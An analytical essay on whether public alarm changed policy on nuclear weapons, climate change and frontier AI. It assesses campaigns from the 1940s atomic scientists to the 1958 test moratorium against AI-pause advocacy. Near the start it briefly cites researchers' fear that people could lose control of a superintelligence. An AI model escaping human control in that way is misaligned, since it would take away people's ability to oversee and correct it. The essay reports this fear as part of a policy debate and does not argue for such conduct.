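# Nuclear, Climate and AI Campaigns: Does Public Alarm Change Policy?

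## The claim and how to test it

Since 1945, fear of catastrophe has been part of three policy disputes, over nuclear weapons, climate change and, since about 2023, artificial intelligence (AI). In the first two, scientists warned of disaster, many people came to fear it, and campaigners pressed governments for laws and treaties. Some laws and treaties followed. People who want to stop the race to build more powerful AI now cite that history as proof that a frightened public can force governments to act, but their critics don't think it proves this.

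The AI dispute concerns frontier AI and superintelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, currently the newest models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, fear a catastrophe because people might lose control of a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also warns of dangers that could arise even if people kept control, such as new biological weapons and wars that begin when one side's AI undermines the other's deterrent. Some critics of the industry dismiss the fear of catastrophe as hype that serves AI companies, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI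 industry*. Semafor reports that enthusiasts for faster development scorn the idea that superintelligence must end in human extinction.

### The nuclear model, its critics and the climate version

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes the fullest case for the nuclear model in *Freeze AI!*, an essay for The Nation. He describes the AI industry as an "Obsoleting Project", a race by companies to replace people with machines, and argues that opponents trying to stop it can copy the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s instead of inventing a new kind of politics. That campaign grew in about two years from a four-page manifesto to a march of an estimated 1 million people.

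Lovely highlights several features of that campaign. It called on both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters could understand this demand without technical training, and it did not require either country to disarm alone. The organisers also sought support from both parties and won local ballots in districts that had voted for Ronald Reagan. These features explain how the movement grew, but most of the disagreement is about whether it then changed what governments did.

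In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, Lovely recalls that his main proposal used to be a "pause button" for AI, which he came to think wholly inadequate. Many of his allies are driven by the fear that AI will destroy humanity, but Wiener (2026), in *AI: What Is to Be Done?*, summarises Lovely's position as that the real threat is the replacement of human labour. Campaigners who share a slogan may fear different things, which makes it harder to say what a government would have to do to satisfy them.

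Noah Rothman, a senior writer at National Review, takes the other side in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026). He was responding to a Semafor report from the day before about an anti-AI group's new campaign, so he was answering the idea more than Lovely's version of it. He describes those who want to freeze AI as the technology's most dogmatic opponents, and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

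Krauthammer's phrase was a condemnation of what the freeze campaign demanded. Whether the campaign had any effect is a separate question, since a government can be influenced by a foolish demand or ignore a wise one. Evidence that the freeze had influence therefore doesn't rebut Krauthammer, and agreeing with him isn't by itself a reason to think the campaign was powerless.

An older and blunter version of the claim comes from climate activism. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a 2023 post by the writer Erik Hoel, who argued that activism was the right move on climate in 1970, even though nobody had a complete plan for solving the problem. Hoel advised people worried about AI to study what works for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". The first of these is a fear appeal, a message that stresses a threat to get people to act.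 Some climate groups have since joined AI protests directly. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names the Sunrise Movement among the partners for a protest on 20 October 2026.

### Four premises

Neither Lovely nor Hoel sets the argument out step by step. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

1. A large part of the public felt alarm about nuclear war, and later about climate change.
2. That alarm, working through organised movements, changed policy.
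3. The new policy reduced the danger.
4. AI resembles the earlier cases in the features that did the work.

From these the campaigner concludes that alarm about AI should spark a similar response.

Premise 1 looks the safest, but its terms need care. Public alarm here means widespread fear of a specific danger, as measured by polls. It differs from organised protest, which may be absent when a country is frightened and which a small committed group can mount while most people feel little. Alarm also differs from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people care or vote about, rather than how they respond when a pollster raises it. Common Dreams' *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide* reports that nuclear war was the top public concern in the United States in 1985, ahead of unemployment. Almost half of Americans now think a nuclear war likely in the coming decade,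 yet nuclear weapons are missing from this year's list of top concerns. The fear remains but its salience has gone, so politicians have much less reason to respond to it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Policy change means a law, a treaty or an official decision, and it has three steps: a government adopts the measure, carries it out, and keeps it in force. Headlines and speeches do not count. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence and written by a member of the research group Social Change Lab, cites the UK Parliament's use of the phrase "climate emergency" as an achievement of the 2019 Extinction Rebellion protests. Under this definition, that counts only as attention until a law or an official decision follows from it.

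Movements rarely write laws, so they depend on elite allies, meaning legislators, officials, scientists or institutions inside the system who take up a demand. The AI campaign has one in Ro Khanna, the Silicon Valley congressman who has called for an international AI treaty with inspections. Such allies complicate premise 2, because they may act on a movement's pressure or on convictions they held before the campaign began. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws a different lesson from nuclear history, that scientists have considerable influence and must answer for how they use it. If that lesson is right, it supports organising laboratory staff at least as much as alarming voters.

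Critics attack premise 3 for nearly opposite reasons. Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026), which reports Khanna's proposal, objects that the Cold War analogy treats the nuclear danger as over, when existing treaties don't regulate "tactical" weapons, smaller bombs for use against military targets. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) objects that people have predicted one technological doom after another, including nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, and civilisation is still here. On that view, there may have been less danger for policy to reduce.

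Survival alone cannot show whether treaties worked, the alarm was exaggerated, or the world was lucky. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* adds that if the worst had happened after the warnings of the 1940s, probably nobody would be left to confirm that the warnings were right. Anyone defending premise 3 needs evidence about specific risks, such as the number of weapons on alert or the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted.

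For premise 4, a resemblance matters only if it lies in whatever made the earlier campaigns work, a condition that campaigners and critics both tend to overlook. Nobody can therefore test premise 4 before settling premise 2. It is not enough that nuclear war and superintelligence are both terrifying. *ai is not inevitable*, an advocate's essay, argues that governments have already restrained nuclear weapons and could restrain AI more easily, because superintelligence does not exist yet. The essay relies on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, and proposes limiting the advanced chips that AI needs. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), says that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack is misleadingly simple.

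### Two readings of "should"

"Alarm about AI should spark a similar response" can be a prediction that a similar response will probably come, given what happened before. It can also be a recommendation that people raise the alarm to bring that response about. Campaign literature often combines the two. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* promises to turn anxiety and anger about AI into a movement strong enough to win federal legislation, with binding rules in place by 1 January 2030. Its claim, "We win because our movement made it inevitable," is a forecast meant to recruit supporters.

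Even if the prediction is true and alarm reliably produces government action, the recommendation may be bad because the action may be the wrong kind. A frightened government can decide to win a race as easily as to end it. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) claims that this has already happened in a way, and that the people most afraid of AI have so far only sped up its development. The writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, expects a mass movement to fall for crude slogans and push misguided proposals. Both criticisms are compatible with the view that protest moves governments.

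The recommendation can also be sound when the prediction is false. A campaign might raise the chance of an effective treaty from 1% to 3%. A prediction that it will succeed would almost certainly be wrong, but someone who thinks the danger is grave and that joining takes little effort may still have good reason to join.

The two readings need different evidence. The prediction is only that governments will respond, so it needs premises 1, 2 and 4 but not premise 3. The recommendation needs all four premises, plus three things that the history of protest cannot provide: a judgement of how dangerous AI is, an estimate of the harm the campaign would do if it misfired, and a comparison with other uses of the same effort. The obvious alternative is what Transformer calls the "inside game", quiet work in laboratories, ministries and think tanks.

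### Counterfactual influence

Premise 2 is a causal claim, so it depends on what would have happened without the campaign. A campaign's counterfactual influence is the difference between the chance of a policy with the campaign and the chance without it. For example, if a hypothetical treaty has a 30% chance when nobody protests and a 40% chance when many people do, the protest's influence is 10 percentage points.

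If the same decade ran 100 times with protest in every run, governments would sign the treaty in 40 of them. Assuming protest never deters a government from signing a treaty it would otherwise have signed, 30 of those treaties would have come without the protest and 10 came because of it. So even when the campaign raised the chance of a treaty and one was signed, the odds are three to one that it would have been signed anyway. In the other 60 runs, observers see no treaty and conclude that the campaign failed, although it had raised the chance of one from 30% to 40%.

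If protest can also provoke a backlash, the 10 points are a net figure. The campaign might have won 15 treaties and wrecked 5. Its lasting effect may be smaller still, because a signature is only the first of the three steps. If half of the treaties collapse within a few years, whether or not protest helped to win them, the 10 extra points at adoption shrink to 5.

Even so, 10 points is not trivial. For a treaty that prevents a war, it would be an enormous achievement. But no one could see the difference, because the decade happens only once.

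### Why the order of events proves little

The usual argument for premise 2 is that the treaty followed the protest. With the same invented numbers, that sequence is only weak evidence that protest helped. If an observer starts out 50% confident that protest raises the chance of a treaty from 30% to 40%, and 50% confident that it leaves the chance at 30%, then after governments sign, the observer's confidence that protest helped should rise to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%.

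Alarm and policy change may also share a cause, which weakens the case that one produced the other. International tension can frighten voters and, separately, give leaders a reason to negotiate. Lovely himself observes that Reagan's militarism brought the freeze coalition together, so the militarism may have affected diplomacy directly as well as through the protest. The same problem arises with a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that puts a danger on the political agenda. Waging Nonviolence cites the Chernobyl disaster as a "trigger event" that mobilised the movement against nuclear power. An accident on that scale also alarms ministers, whether or not anyone protests.

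Policy may change after public alarm because leaders had already decided to change it. The Common Dreams essay on "civilizational suicide" moves from public worry in 1985 to the start of arms control, and in the same sentence credits Mikhail Gorbachev and Reagan. The order of events fits both explanations, public worry and the leaders' own decisions. The essay also says that the climate warnings of 1988 brought no adequate response, so by its own account alarm is not always enough.

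The choice of examples can also mislead. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from the British movement to abolish slavery. People remember that movement because it won, which makes it a natural example. Suppose ten campaigns have no effect, but each has a 30% chance of seeing its treaty signed anyway. On average, three will. A writer who describes only those three will have a perfect record of protest followed by success, but that record is not evidence that protest works.

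Critics can also misuse the order of events. A leader who had decided before a campaign began may have done so under pressure from an earlier one, and a movement that never won its own demand may have made a lesser measure possible.

### The four questions

Each historical case therefore has to answer the same four questions, and so does AI:

1. Who was afraid of what?
2. What did campaigners demand?
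3. What did government do, and did it last?
4. What shows that alarm made the difference?

The first tests premise 1, for which polls from the time are preferable to later memories of the public mood. The second is included because a government can act after a protest without doing what the protesters asked, and the gap between demand and result is a clue to who was in charge. The third applies the three steps of adoption, execution and survival. It also partly tests premise 3, since a lapsed treaty no longer restrains anyone.

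The fourth is the hardest, and the kind of evidence matters more than the amount. Records of what officials intended before a movement grew are very useful, especially if the plan later changed and nothing else had. So are comparisons between places that faced a similar danger with different amounts of protest, as long as they include cases where protest failed. Memoirs are less useful, because campaigners like to claim victories and statesmen don't like to admit that protest influenced them.

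## 1945 to 1953: the atomic scientists' warnings

The first campaigners against a nuclear arms race were people who had built the bomb. In June 1945, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, finished a secret memorandum for the War Department. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned in *The Franck Report* that Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years and that no country could monopolise the world's uranium. They thought a bigger American stockpile would give little protection, because a rival afraid of being outgunned might strike first. If nations failed to agree on international control, the only defence they could suggest was to disperse America's cities and factories across the country.

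Franck and colleagues thought a surprise atomic attack on Japan would make an international agreement on nuclear weapons less likely, since few governments would trust a country that had built the bomb in secret and then suddenly used it. They proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of foreign representatives. Because polls showed that Americans disapproved of using poison gas even to shorten the war, they also felt certain that people who understood nuclear weapons would support all attempts to make their use impossible.

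The officials in charge asked four scientific advisers about a demonstration of the bomb. The four replied that they could propose none likely to end the war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The physicist Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then joined 68 colleagues in a petition to President Harry Truman against dropping the bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* counts these among several early efforts that failed.

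### A campaign built on fear

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. Groups from the Manhattan Project's sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in the autumn of 1945 and soon renamed it the Federation of American Scientists. *One World or None*, a book of essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others, appeared in March 1946. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison described what a single bomb would do to New York. Later that year Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money to educate the public about the danger of atomic weapons.

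The historian Paul Boyer shows in *Fallout* (1998) that the scientists frightened the public deliberately. He quotes the chemist Harold Urey's opening line in Collier's magazine, "I write this to frighten you," and the advice a speaker got from the office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago: "Scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background." A Chicago radio station described the city after an imagined atomic attack, permanently closed off with its dead unburied. Reader's Digest published a scenario in which 389,101 New Yorkers were dead or missing. The frightening speeches and broadcasts always ended with an appeal for international control, which the scientists believed was the only alternative to human extinction.

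Some people who shared the scientists' worries disliked their use of fear. Bohr wanted more emphasis on what nations could achieve by cooperating. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years, and called fear "an unreliable ally". Boyer notes that Lilienthal had a motive, because his job included promoting the peaceful uses of atomic energy. But his objection was practical, and psychologists have since tested objections of this kind in experiments on fear appeals.

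### How frightened people were

The campaign reached a public that knew about the bomb but was mostly concerned with other things. In October 1945, when Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country over the next year, 42% said jobs, 32% said strikes and labour troubles, and only 2% mentioned controlling the atomic bomb. According to Boyer, polls that autumn also found overwhelming support for the bombing of Japan.

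The fullest evidence comes from a study that the US Social Science Research Council proposed in 1946. Interviewers questioned people in June and again in August, before and after the Navy's bomb tests at Bikini atoll. Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues (1947) published the complete results in *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs*, and Eberhart (1947), one of the investigators, summarised the longer interviews for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. About 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, and hardly anyone doubted its power. Yet half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

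Only about one in seven of the people who were not worried gave a reason for thinking the bomb posed no threat, such as the American monopoly or the prospect of a defence. Most accepted that there was a danger but saw no point in dwelling on something they couldn't control. One person Eberhart quotes knew the bomb could destroy cities but left the worrying to the government. Another, who picked apples for a dollar a bushel, saw no reason to think about the bomb at all.

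The public's views on policy were even less encouraging for the scientists. A large majority of those who had heard of the United Nations (UN) opposed giving it control of the bomb. Most of them thought the proposal meant handing the secret to foreign countries, and many held this view despite having just told the interviewer that other countries would soon have bombs anyway. A third of all those interviewed could not say, even in general terms, what the UN was for. Eberhart also found that some people took comfort from the bomb's horrors, which the campaigners had not foreseen. These people reasoned that no government would dare to start a war in which anyone might use it.

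This is hard to reconcile with Boyer's account of a fear that pervaded all levels of society. His evidence comes largely from editorials, letters, sermons and magazines, written by people with an unusual interest in the subject. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, whom Boyer quotes, thought the disquiet was strongest among "the more sober and thoughtful sections of our nation". The first shock may also have worn off by the summer of 1946, and people may play down their worries to an interviewer. Even allowing for that, the bomb was not a prominent public concern. The Franck Report's prediction was also wrong, because Americans understood how destructive the bomb was and preferred to keep it.

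### Who would own the uranium

The US government proposed international control anyway. In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with a board of five consultants to do most of the work. Lilienthal chaired the board, and Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was a member. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

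The consultants doubted that inspection of rival national industries could work. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which can be used in bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what each country meant to do with plants it was allowed to run. The Franck Report had suggested rationing uranium ore or keeping exact accounts of every pound mined. The consultants instead proposed removing the dangerous activities from national control.

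An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and search continuously for new ones. It would also run the plants that turned these materials into bomb fuel. Countries could have small amounts for research, medicine and other uses that the consultants considered safe. Inspection would be simpler because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would break the rules, whether or not its purpose was peaceful. If a country seized the authority's plants, everyone would know, and other governments would have perhaps a year to respond before that country had bombs.

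Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan, and Baruch presented it at the UN on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority and added two features that dominated the debate.

One was the order of events. Countries would first agree on a treaty, fix the penalties for cheating and set up the authority, which would survey their uranium and take over the dangerous plants. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge only once this system was working. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the United States could also have gone on making bombs for part of the transition, but Baruch stated the sequence as a condition.

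Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto its decisions. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic treaty. Acheson thought this demand added nothing useful, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were, and that it gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.

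Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing to reverse the sequence. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty coming into force, and arrangements for control would follow. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors and stop its own bomb work while the Americans still had bombs, trusting an authority in which countries friendly to Washington would probably hold a majority. The United States, under Gromyko's plan, would have given up its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get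 past a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

A better offer might have failed too. Joseph Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943, and after Hiroshima he gave it similar priority to the one the Americans had given theirs. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he reportedly told the programme's leaders, "Hiroshima has shaken the whole world. The balance has been destroyed!" If he saw it that way, he would probably have rejected any plan that left the Americans with the only bombs, even for a few years.

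American public opinion gave Truman no reason to try a more generous proposal. The main complaint Eberhart heard about American diplomacy was that the government was "giving in" too much. Public alarm did not put international control on the agenda either. The consultants started from a political commitment the United States had already made, and Truman had promised talks on the subject in October 1945, before the scientists had a national organisation. Scientists did shape the proposal, but mainly through Oppenheimer's place on the board.

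### Civilian control at home

The scientists had more success influencing legislation. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving military officers to run the atomic energy programme and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Its sponsors expected to pass it quickly. Scientists from the Manhattan Project went to Washington, lobbied members of Congress against it and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman withdrew his support from the May–Johnson bill, and in August 1946 he signed McMahon's as the Atomic Energy Act. The act put the programme, including bombs, under a commission of five civilians.

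There is decent evidence that the campaign made a difference here, because the government changed its plan after the scientists attacked it. They weren't the only cause, since some of Truman's own officials also objected to military control and might have amended the bill without the scientists' help. But the scientists had advantages in this fight that they lacked in the other. They were trying to stop a particular bill, Congress needed their expertise to understand it, and no foreign government had to agree.

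The law also had a lasting effect. Congress rewrote it in 1954 and abolished the commission twenty years later, but a civilian department is still in charge of making American nuclear weapons. The scientists' victory was limited, however. The act forbade sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, a wartime partner, and the civilian commissioners kept producing bombs. Boyer calls the result "the appearance of civilian control" and says the movement otherwise achieved practically nothing.

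### Did fear feed the arms race?

Boyer goes further, arguing that the campaign backfired. He developed the argument in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), his history of American culture in the first five years after Hiroshima, and restated it in *Fallout*. The scientists taught people that the bomb was terrifying and assumed they would want to abolish it. But a frightened person could just as reasonably want more bombs than the enemy. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, most Americans came to want that, and the fear the scientists had stirred up built support for American nuclear superiority. Landau-Taylor's claim that alarm about AI speeds up its development is the same kind of argument.

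Boyer's strongest evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report and edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In January 1951 Rabinowitch wrote that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated", because they had learned how destructive the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best escape. He concluded that scientists, "while trying to frighten men into rationality," had driven many into "abject fear or blind hatred". This admission of failure from a leading campaigner deserves some weight, but it is one man's judgement, made during the Korean War, and he could have overestimated the harm the campaign did.

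Boyer is inconsistent about how large an effect the campaign had. He writes at one point that its main effect was "probably" to stimulate support for stockpiling, and at another that the arms race was rooted in the terror the scientists had cultivated. He also acknowledges that Soviet policy and anti-communism helped to end the scientists' influence. His stronger claim, about the roots of the arms race, is hard to reconcile with the dates.

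The Soviet Union entered the nuclear arms race before the scientists' campaign began, and Stalin understood the bomb's importance without their warnings. Americans were already firmly against giving up the bomb in the summer of 1946, when most of them said they weren't worried. Eberhart traced their attitude largely to mistrust of Russia and enormous confidence in American science. Those motives can lead people to support nuclear superiority even if they aren't afraid.

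Later events frightened people more than the lectures had. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years sooner than some American officials had expected. Michael Krepon's history of arms control, *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, describes another strong wave of fear across American society after that test, and further waves over the hydrogen bomb and Korea. In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, 28% of Americans favoured using the atomic bomb there. A little over a year later, with China in the war and the fighting deadlocked, slightly more than half told Gallup they would drop it on "military targets". The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the rise came after the scientists' movement had, by Boyer's own account, lost most of its influence.

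Anti-communism had also made it risky for scientists to argue for negotiation. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of Jessica Wang's book on the period, describes how Oppenheimer, the best known of them, went through a humiliating hearing and lost his security clearance. A public that heard less and less about negotiation was unlikely to learn the second half of Rabinowitch's lesson.

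The weaker version of Boyer's argument still holds. The campaign probably did not cause the American build-up, since other causes were enough to produce it. But the campaign did nothing to stop the build-up, and vivid descriptions of the bomb's power were at least as useful to people who wanted more bombs as to people who wanted none.

### The hydrogen bomb

The government made its next big decision, on the hydrogen bomb, with almost no public involvement. The bomb, then known as the "Super", was expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers led by Oppenheimer recommended against a rush to build it. Most of the atomic energy commissioners, including Lilienthal, agreed. Edward Teller, other scientists, senior military officers and members of Congress wanted to go ahead. The two sides argued in secret for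 three months, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue.

Truman's main reason seems to have been the Soviet Union. Time's *Brink of Armageddon* reports that when he heard about Teller's design he asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?", and that Washington suspected, correctly, that the Soviets were developing their own Super. Public feeling may have played a smaller part. A senator had let slip the bomb's existence on television in November, and Lilienthal wrote in his journal that Truman complained there had been so much talk and excitement since then that he had no real alternative but to go ahead. If so, alarm helped push Truman toward building the bomb, the opposite of what the scientists had hoped for.

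Most Americans, though, could react only after the announcement, and Boyer writes that they overwhelmingly supported it. Twelve physicists asked the government in February to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, but it did not. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in the Pacific in November 1952. Nine weeks later, in his last State of the Union message, Truman told Congress that a war with such weapons could destroy civilisation, roughly as Urey and his colleagues had been saying since 1945.

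## 1954 to 1972: fallout, missile sites and the first treaties

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll, in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15 megatons, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Physicists usually attribute the excess to lithium-7 in the fuel, which the designers had expected to contribute little. The full explanation remains classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of government records with commentary.

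The bomb exploded on a coral reef, so the fireball sucked up crushed coral and made it radioactive. The ash fell downwind on inhabited atolls, from which American forces evacuated 236 people, and on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard. The boat was 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger area. Researchers later estimated the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, compared with a limit of 3.9 for American atomic workers. The US government had hoped to control what the public learned about the test, but the men came home sick, and one of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

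In 1946 most Americans accepted that the bomb was dangerous but saw no point in dwelling on it. Fallout was harder to ignore because it came down in peacetime and got into food. *Political Fallout*, by the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, describes how Japanese officials checked tuna against the strictest available standard to reassure shoppers. The checks turned up more contaminated fish and caused a national panic. Housewives in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and by August 1955 about 30 million people, roughly a third of Japan's population, had signed it.

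None of those people could vote in the United States, which went on testing. The Marshall Islanders, whom the United States governed on behalf of the UN, petitioned the UN to stop the tests in their islands or at least make them safer. American officials called their suggestions "eminently reasonable" and kept using the islands for tests. Within two months of Bravo, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, rejected a moratorium on testing because they thought the Soviet Union would use the pause to catch up. President Dwight Eisenhower was less comfortable, and told his advisers that May, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Foreign alarm reached the president almost at once, but it took more than four years to change policy.

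### From the test site to the milk bottle

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter elements, including strontium-90, a radioactive form of strontium. A large bomb throws the strontium into the stratosphere, where winds can carry it around the world for months or years before it sinks and rain washes it down. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of the strontium passes into their milk. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, a child who drinks the milk builds a little strontium into growing bones and teeth. Half of it decays in about 29 years. As it decays, it irradiates the bone and marrow around it, which can cause cancer.

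It was unclear how much harm fallout did, and this uncertainty became a political issue. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing damaged health, though its internal studies raised doubts about strontium-90 in food. In June 1956, an American and a British scientific committee published separate reports. Both were similarly reassuring about genetic damage, but they disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90. Higuchi argues that this public disagreement made fallout a lasting part of the test ban debate, because supporters of a ban could now call for a halt to testing as a precaution.

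In December 1958, scientists and residents in St. Louis, Missouri, began collecting milk teeth to measure the contamination themselves. Their Baby Tooth Survey eventually gathered 320,000 teeth through schools, churches, dentists and scout groups, and gave each child a badge reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". According to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021), volunteers sorted the teeth by type, place, date of birth and whether the child had been bottle-fed or breast-fed. A university chemist then crushed and dissolved them in batches to measure the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. A tooth absorbs most of its strontium late in pregnancy and in early infancy, so the ratio reflects how contaminated the diet was around the time of birth.

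The front teeth of bottle-fed children born in late 1951 contained an average of 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The average for those born in late 1954 was 0.588, more than three times as much. The survey measured exposure and could not show whether any child would fall ill. Its organisers wanted to follow the donors' health for 10 to 15 years but never did.

Alvarez and Mangano say the tooth survey's results hastened the test ban treaty. Mangano runs the group that now owns the leftover teeth, so he has an interest in the survey being seen as important. The survey began after the great powers had stopped testing, and the physician Louise Reiss published the first results in late 1961, after they had resumed. Any influence must therefore have come in the two years before the treaty. By then President John F. Kennedy's science adviser had received the findings and discussed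 them with him.

### What the campaigners wanted

The fallout scare gave peace campaigners a demand that was easy to explain. In 1957 the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped to found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE. It launched publicly that November with a newspaper advertisement in which 48 prominent Americans called on all countries to suspend nuclear tests immediately. They argued that a halt would end the contamination and provide "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures for a similar appeal and took it to the UN in January 1958. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's marches drew as many as 150,000 people at their height.

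Women Strike for Peace began after nuclear testing resumed. On 1 November 1961, women across the United States left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate. The organisers estimated that 50,000 took part in 60 cities. The women presented themselves as mothers worried about fallout in their children's milk, which made it awkward for officials to dismiss them as radicals.

It is harder to say how alarmed everyone else was. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* cites polls showing overwhelming support for abolishing nuclear weapons, but such polls are weak evidence of how much the issue mattered to people. Better evidence comes from politicians, who behaved as if public opinion on testing mattered. Adlai Stevenson made a halt to tests a main theme of his 1956 presidential campaign, although he lost.

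### The moratorium of 1958

The first official change was a temporary halt to testing. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. In August Eisenhower offered a one-year pause if the others agreed, with talks on a permanent ban to begin on 31 October. All three countries rushed to carry out more tests before the deadline. They had conducted 231 atmospheric tests since 1953, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

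There is good evidence that public alarm contributed, because officials who did not share it said so in private. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, warned Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" of more testing would be "outweighed by the political losses", according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*. Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil", but that "people have been brought to believe that it is", as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts for History News Network. Neither man was persuaded that fallout was dangerous, but both thought the public's fear had made testing too politically damaging.

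The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that American and foreign protest together made a test ban the first item on the government's arms control agenda. In his account, Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred other proposals, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Burr and Montford describe Eisenhower as more interested in a halt to testing than Knopf does, but unwilling to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, so in both accounts he needed pressure to act.

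The Soviet announcement also put pressure on Washington, but only because so many people already disliked the tests. In August 1958, an international conference of experts reported that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. Eisenhower made his offer the next day. Without the report, he would have had much more trouble answering the Pentagon, which wanted to keep testing.

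The pause in testing lasted nearly three years, from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists several problems in the talks, including doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing and each side's wish to win the propaganda contest. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium during a crisis over Berlin. Its leaders were under pressure from their own military to test and did not risk losing an election if they did.

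The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, but Kennedy waited about eight months before testing in the atmosphere. Wittner attributes the delay to renewed protest, though the laboratories also needed time to prepare. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. They had adopted the moratorium and observed it for a while, but it did not survive a confrontation between them.

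### Why the ban left out underground tests

A nuclear test in the atmosphere is easy to detect from abroad, because its debris drifts across borders and distant instruments can pick up its sound and electromagnetic pulse. An underground test mostly produces seismic waves, which can look like those of a small earthquake. To tell the two apart, American negotiators wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, as it had over the Baruch Plan.

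Both sides had motives beyond the science. Eisenhower saw inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought inspectors would be spies. He had also boasted of far more missiles than he possessed, and he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

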